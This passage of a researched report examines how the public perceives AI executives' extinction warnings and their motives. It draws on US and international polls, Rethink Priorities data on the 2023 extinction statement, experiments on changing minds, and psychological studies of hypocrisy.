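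The low ranking probably matters more to lawmakers than the high level of fear, because they can safely ignore an opinion that three-quarters of voters share if almost none of those voters will base their vote on it.

### Outside the United States

The September polls described above questioned only Americans, who are unusually uneasy about AI. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited. The share was about half in the United States and Italy, and 16 per cent in South Korea.

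Pew's question covers everything from chatbots to job losses, so people who say they aren't worried haven't necessarily considered extinction and dismissed it. Outside the United States, there are few comparable polls on extinction itself or on trust in the leaders of AI companies. The shortage is greatest in China, where people may be reluctant to criticise official policy to a pollster.

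## How people read the warnings and the motives behind them

No published poll appears to have asked the public directly whether AI executives believe their warnings of extinction or give them to promote their products. Pollsters have asked how dangerous AI is, whether people trust its makers and what those makers want. Journalists sometimes treat the answers as if they showed what people think of the warnings. When Politico found in September 2026 that most Americans saw at least a moderate risk to humanity from AI, Landymore presented this in Futurism as Americans "buying" what AI leaders had told them. But Politico's question was about AI, and someone who had never heard the warnings could have given the same answer.

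### Musk's warning

*Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), by the polling firm Slingshot Strategies, is the closest thing to a test of an AI company's warning. The firm had 1,087 American adults answer questions aloud into a microphone between 23 March and 3 April, then transcribed and sorted their answers.

One question quoted Elon Musk calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and ended, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?" A majority did not trust him. Several people pointed out, without prompting, that Musk was warning about AI while building it. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and track record made him better placed than most people to deal with the danger.

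According to the firm's summary, the warnings still "landed with many respondents." At least some people seem to have accepted what Musk said about AI without trusting him to do anything about it. It is hard to conclude more, because the summary gives no percentages for this question, and trusting someone to manage a risk depends on his competence and character as well as his honesty. People who think Musk is sincere but reckless would answer no, as would people who think he is lying.

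The answers may also reflect views of Musk more than views of AI executives in general. In an item that appears earlier in the published results, respondents were told that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. If the interview followed the same order, people heard this shortly before deciding whether to trust Musk with AI's risks. Most respondents knew too little about the other AI companies to tell them apart.

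Respondents in the study also heard that an unnamed executive had told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The main reaction was fear, and 48 per cent expressed either fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. Some called for regulation and others were resigned, but the summary doesn't mention anyone suspecting the executive of advertising. Since the question was about jobs and asked only how the warning made people feel, the result can't show that Musk's name caused the distrust. It does suggest that people don't automatically ask what industry insiders gain from their warnings.

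### The motives people see

From 13 to 15 May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies were encouraging the use of AI for each of four reasons.

| Reason | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 75% |
| To replace human workers | 78% | 83% | 71% |
| To make scientific and medical advances | 71% | 70% | 79% |
| To make tasks easier for people | 68% | 65% | 76% |

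Most people saw good and bad motives together. Even with the smallest possible overlap between the two answers, at least 49 per cent of adults thought that the companies wanted both power and scientific progress. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) describes power and replacing workers as the "top motives", but people answered yes or no to each reason. The poll therefore measures how many people saw each motive, and a respondent who thought power was a minor motive could still have said yes to it.

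The question was also about why companies encourage people to use AI, which is different from why their leaders warn about it. People who think the companies want power might see the warnings as a way to get it, or might find them baffling because a frightened public could take that power away.

In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 American adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Corporate responsibility and trust, a theme that includes profit motives, was raised by 32 per cent, and long-term existential risk by 20 per cent. One woman wanted the companies kept out of regulation because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits". That is close to the charge of regulatory capture, though she was talking about the companies' decisions and not their warnings. None of YouGov's 13 themes is that AI leaders exaggerate the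 danger, although the broad theme of trust could include a few such complaints. The participants had chosen to chat with an AI interviewer, so they don't represent the country.

Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) reports that 56 per cent of 216 computer science professors at leading American universities thought corporate leaders were somewhat or extremely "disingenuous" in calling for AI regulation. The professors answered in late October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. They were judging the calls for regulation, however, and an executive who fears extinction can still be insincere about wanting strict rules. The survey also found that 72 per cent of the professors were optimistic about where AI would end up.

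A poll that offered "sincere" and "promotional" as alternatives would force people to choose between two answers that can both be true. Three questions to the same people would work better:

1. The heads of some AI companies say that AI could cause human extinction. How many of them do you think believe this: all, most, some, few or none?
2. Does saying this mostly help their companies, mostly hurt them or make little difference?
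3. Whatever you think of these executives, how likely is it that AI will cause human extinction within the next 50 years?

Each question would need a "don't know" option. The first two would show how many people share Serazio's view that a warning can be honest and still work as advertising. Comparing the first with the third would show whether people who doubt the executives also doubt the danger. Asking the third question first for half the sample would also show whether thinking about motives changes people's estimates of the risk.

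### Reactions to the 2023 statement

The best evidence on how people received a particular warning is a poll from the week of the extinction statement. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 American adults online on 2 and 3 June. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023) adjusted the sample to match the population and estimated that 59 per cent agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed.

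People could agree that the risk should be a global priority without thinking it was large. Asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the poll's respondents gave a median answer of 15 per cent, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent, and 13 per cent of people said there was no chance. A minority of very high answers pulled the average up to 26 per cent. Most people, 68 per cent, worried about AI's effects in their daily lives only a little or not at all.

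Answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that offered verbal options, an estimated 66 per cent chose "not at all likely" for extinction. Many people who choose that option would apparently give a small number rather than zero if asked for a percentage.

Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of these respondents, 31 per cent disagreed with the statement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their reasons into themes, and one explanation could include several themes.

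| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

All of these reasons are about the claim itself, not about who signed the statement or what the signatories stood to gain. Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war ("It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote), and others thought climate change was more urgent. One respondent was reassured because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message, though that is a poor answer to a warning about future systems.

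The last row of the table represents only two people, which implies that about 330 people disagreed with the statement. That sample is large enough to show that suspicion of the signatories was not a leading reason for rejecting the statement in 2023. Suspicion may well have become more common since, because the companies have grown much larger and critics have had three more years to accuse them of hype. People who distrust the signatories may also not think to mention them when asked to explain their view of the statement.

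### Whether warnings change minds

Early in 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, tested several news items on 500 American and Dutch adults. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after watching or reading one item. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, the average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos had more effect than articles.

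The study had no comparison group, and people who answer the same question twice within minutes can guess which way the researchers expect their answers to change. It also did not follow participants to find out how long the effect lasted.

One of the videos was a warning from Musk and another was a CNN report about the physicist Stephen Hawking's fears, but they don't allow a reliable comparison between a speaker who had something to sell and one who didn't. Each item had only 50 viewers per survey, so the share of people it influenced would have to differ by about 19 points between two surveys before chance became an unlikely explanation. The videos also differed in content. And Musk had not yet launched xAI, so viewers had less reason to see him as warning about his own product.

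*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a larger change in an unusual audience, people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation in a series of science book events at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Their initial median was more than three times the one Elsey and Moss found among Americans in 2023, although the questions were different. The people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. Both studies suggest that a warning can raise people's estimates at least briefly, but neither measured what the audience thought of the speaker's motives.

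Raising people's estimates of the risk is also easier than getting them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about several AI risks on 1,063 people. Existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. The researchers, who want the public to demand stronger rules, argue that this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives.

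If they are right, people may turn away from an extinction warning without doubting the speaker. Companies and campaigners might then find the public just as unmoved when a more trusted spokesperson delivers the warning.

### Whether it matters who gives the warning

No published experiment appears to have attributed the same warning of human extinction from AI to different speakers. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction varied the headlines' subject, and Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes. The closest evidence comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys from 2023 to 2025, which asked Americans to rate different kinds of scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* gives the following scores on a five-point scale, where higher is better.

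| Quality | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56–3.60 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19–3.22 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.26–2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85–2.93 |

Even a professor of AI with no shares in any company may start with less trust than a professor of climate science, so asking independent experts may not settle the matter. Party politics is not the main reason for the low scores, because political ideology explained only 2 to 7 per cent of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31 per cent for climate scientists. The scores also hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became much more familiar.

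AI scientists did worst on unintended consequences in the Annenberg surveys. People who gave them a low score on this suspect that AI research is causing harm that nobody planned, which is close to what AI executives themselves say. People can therefore distrust those who build AI and still believe their warnings, as respondents to Quinnipiac University's September poll seem to. However, respondents to the Annenberg surveys rated scientists, and executives might score higher or lower.

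An experiment could measure fairly cheaply how much the speaker's identity matters. Researchers would show the same sentence about extinction to four groups of 500 people. One group would see it attributed to the head of an AI company, another to a university scientist, and a third to a researcher who had just resigned from an AI company. The fourth would see no name. Everyone would then rate how likely extinction was and whether the speaker believed the warning. With groups this size, a difference of more than about 6 points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance.

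The results would also show what people think an executive gains from the warning. In the 1966 experiments with criminals and prosecutors, speakers were more persuasive when they argued against their own interests. If people think talk of extinction hurts an AI company, its chief executive should be at least as persuasive as the scientist. If they think it helps sell the product, the chief executive should be less persuasive than the scientist or the researcher who resigned.

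### How people judge hypocrites

The people who pointed out that Musk was building what he warned about were accusing him of hypocrisy. In 2017 the psychologists Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand proposed that people dislike hypocrites for falsely signalling that they behave well. Someone who criticises others for wasting energy implies that he doesn't waste it himself. If he does, he has misled people about his own conduct as well as behaving badly.

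Their experiments supported this explanation. People were more convinced that a speaker behaved well when he condemned a bad act than when he directly said that he behaved well. If he turned out to be guilty of the act, they judged him more harshly than someone who had simply lied about behaving well. But they did not judge a speaker negatively if he condemned the act and admitted that he sometimes did it too. Admitting to an unrelated fault didn't have the same benefit.

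AI executives are in some ways like the speakers who admitted their inconsistency, since people who hear Dario Amodei warn about powerful AI are unlikely to conclude that Anthropic isn't building it. On this theory, the fact that these executives are building it should not by itself make people very angry.

A company that warns gravely of extinction appears to be taking unusual care, and the warning can hurt the company if that impression is false. OpenAI's failure to give its safety team the computing power it had promised fits the experiments better than its decision to build AI at all. The finding about unrelated faults suggests that a company can't make up for a broken safety promise by admitting, in general terms, that its work is dangerous.

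The comparison is limited because the experiments dealt with ordinary moral failings. A listener may forgive someone who admits to wasting energy because everybody has such weaknesses. An executive who says that his product might kill everyone and that he is right to build it is asking the listener to accept an argument about competition rather than forgive a weakness. The admission could make things worse, as it did for Vitalik Buterin, who was disturbed because he thought the employees were sincere.

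In 2009 Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz studied how consumers react when a company's conduct conflicts with its statements about social responsibility. Consumers saw more hypocrisy when the statement came before the bad conduct than when it came after, and seeing hypocrisy lowered their opinion of the company. These effects were weaker if the company had prepared people for the possibility that it would fall short.

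Anthropic's promise to pause fits the more damaging order, because the company made it in 2023 and dropped it in 2026. Anthropic has also openly described its strategy as a bet that might be wrong, which roughly resembles the preparation that Wagner and his colleagues tested. But a warning about a product differs from a promise to behave well. People learn that a promise was unreliable when a company breaks it, but if the company builds something it has called dangerous, they might conclude that the warning was false, that the company is greedy, or that it believes the race argument. Neither study shows which conclusion people would draw.

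If companies lose trust when their actions contradict their warnings, they might regain some by acting on those warnings. In August 2026, Just Capital asked 1,000 American adults about pausing or slowing AI development so that each model could be evaluated more carefully (*People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). In the survey, 51 per cent said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, but only 18 per cent said it would do so a lot. Among people who thought a pause would make no difference, 43 per cent explained that it would not change their distrust of AI. Respondents were predicting their reactions to a pause that has not happened, and people often get such predictions wrong. A pause forced by a government would also reveal much less about the companies' beliefs than one they chose.

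The interviewer told Slingshot's respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. Supporters of both parties praised Anthropic, and some people treated the blacklisting as a point in its favour. One 27-year-old man said it "should get a medal". The refusal concerned surveillance and weapons, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's leaders fear extinction, but the reaction shows that some people give a company credit when it makes a sacrifice for its principles.
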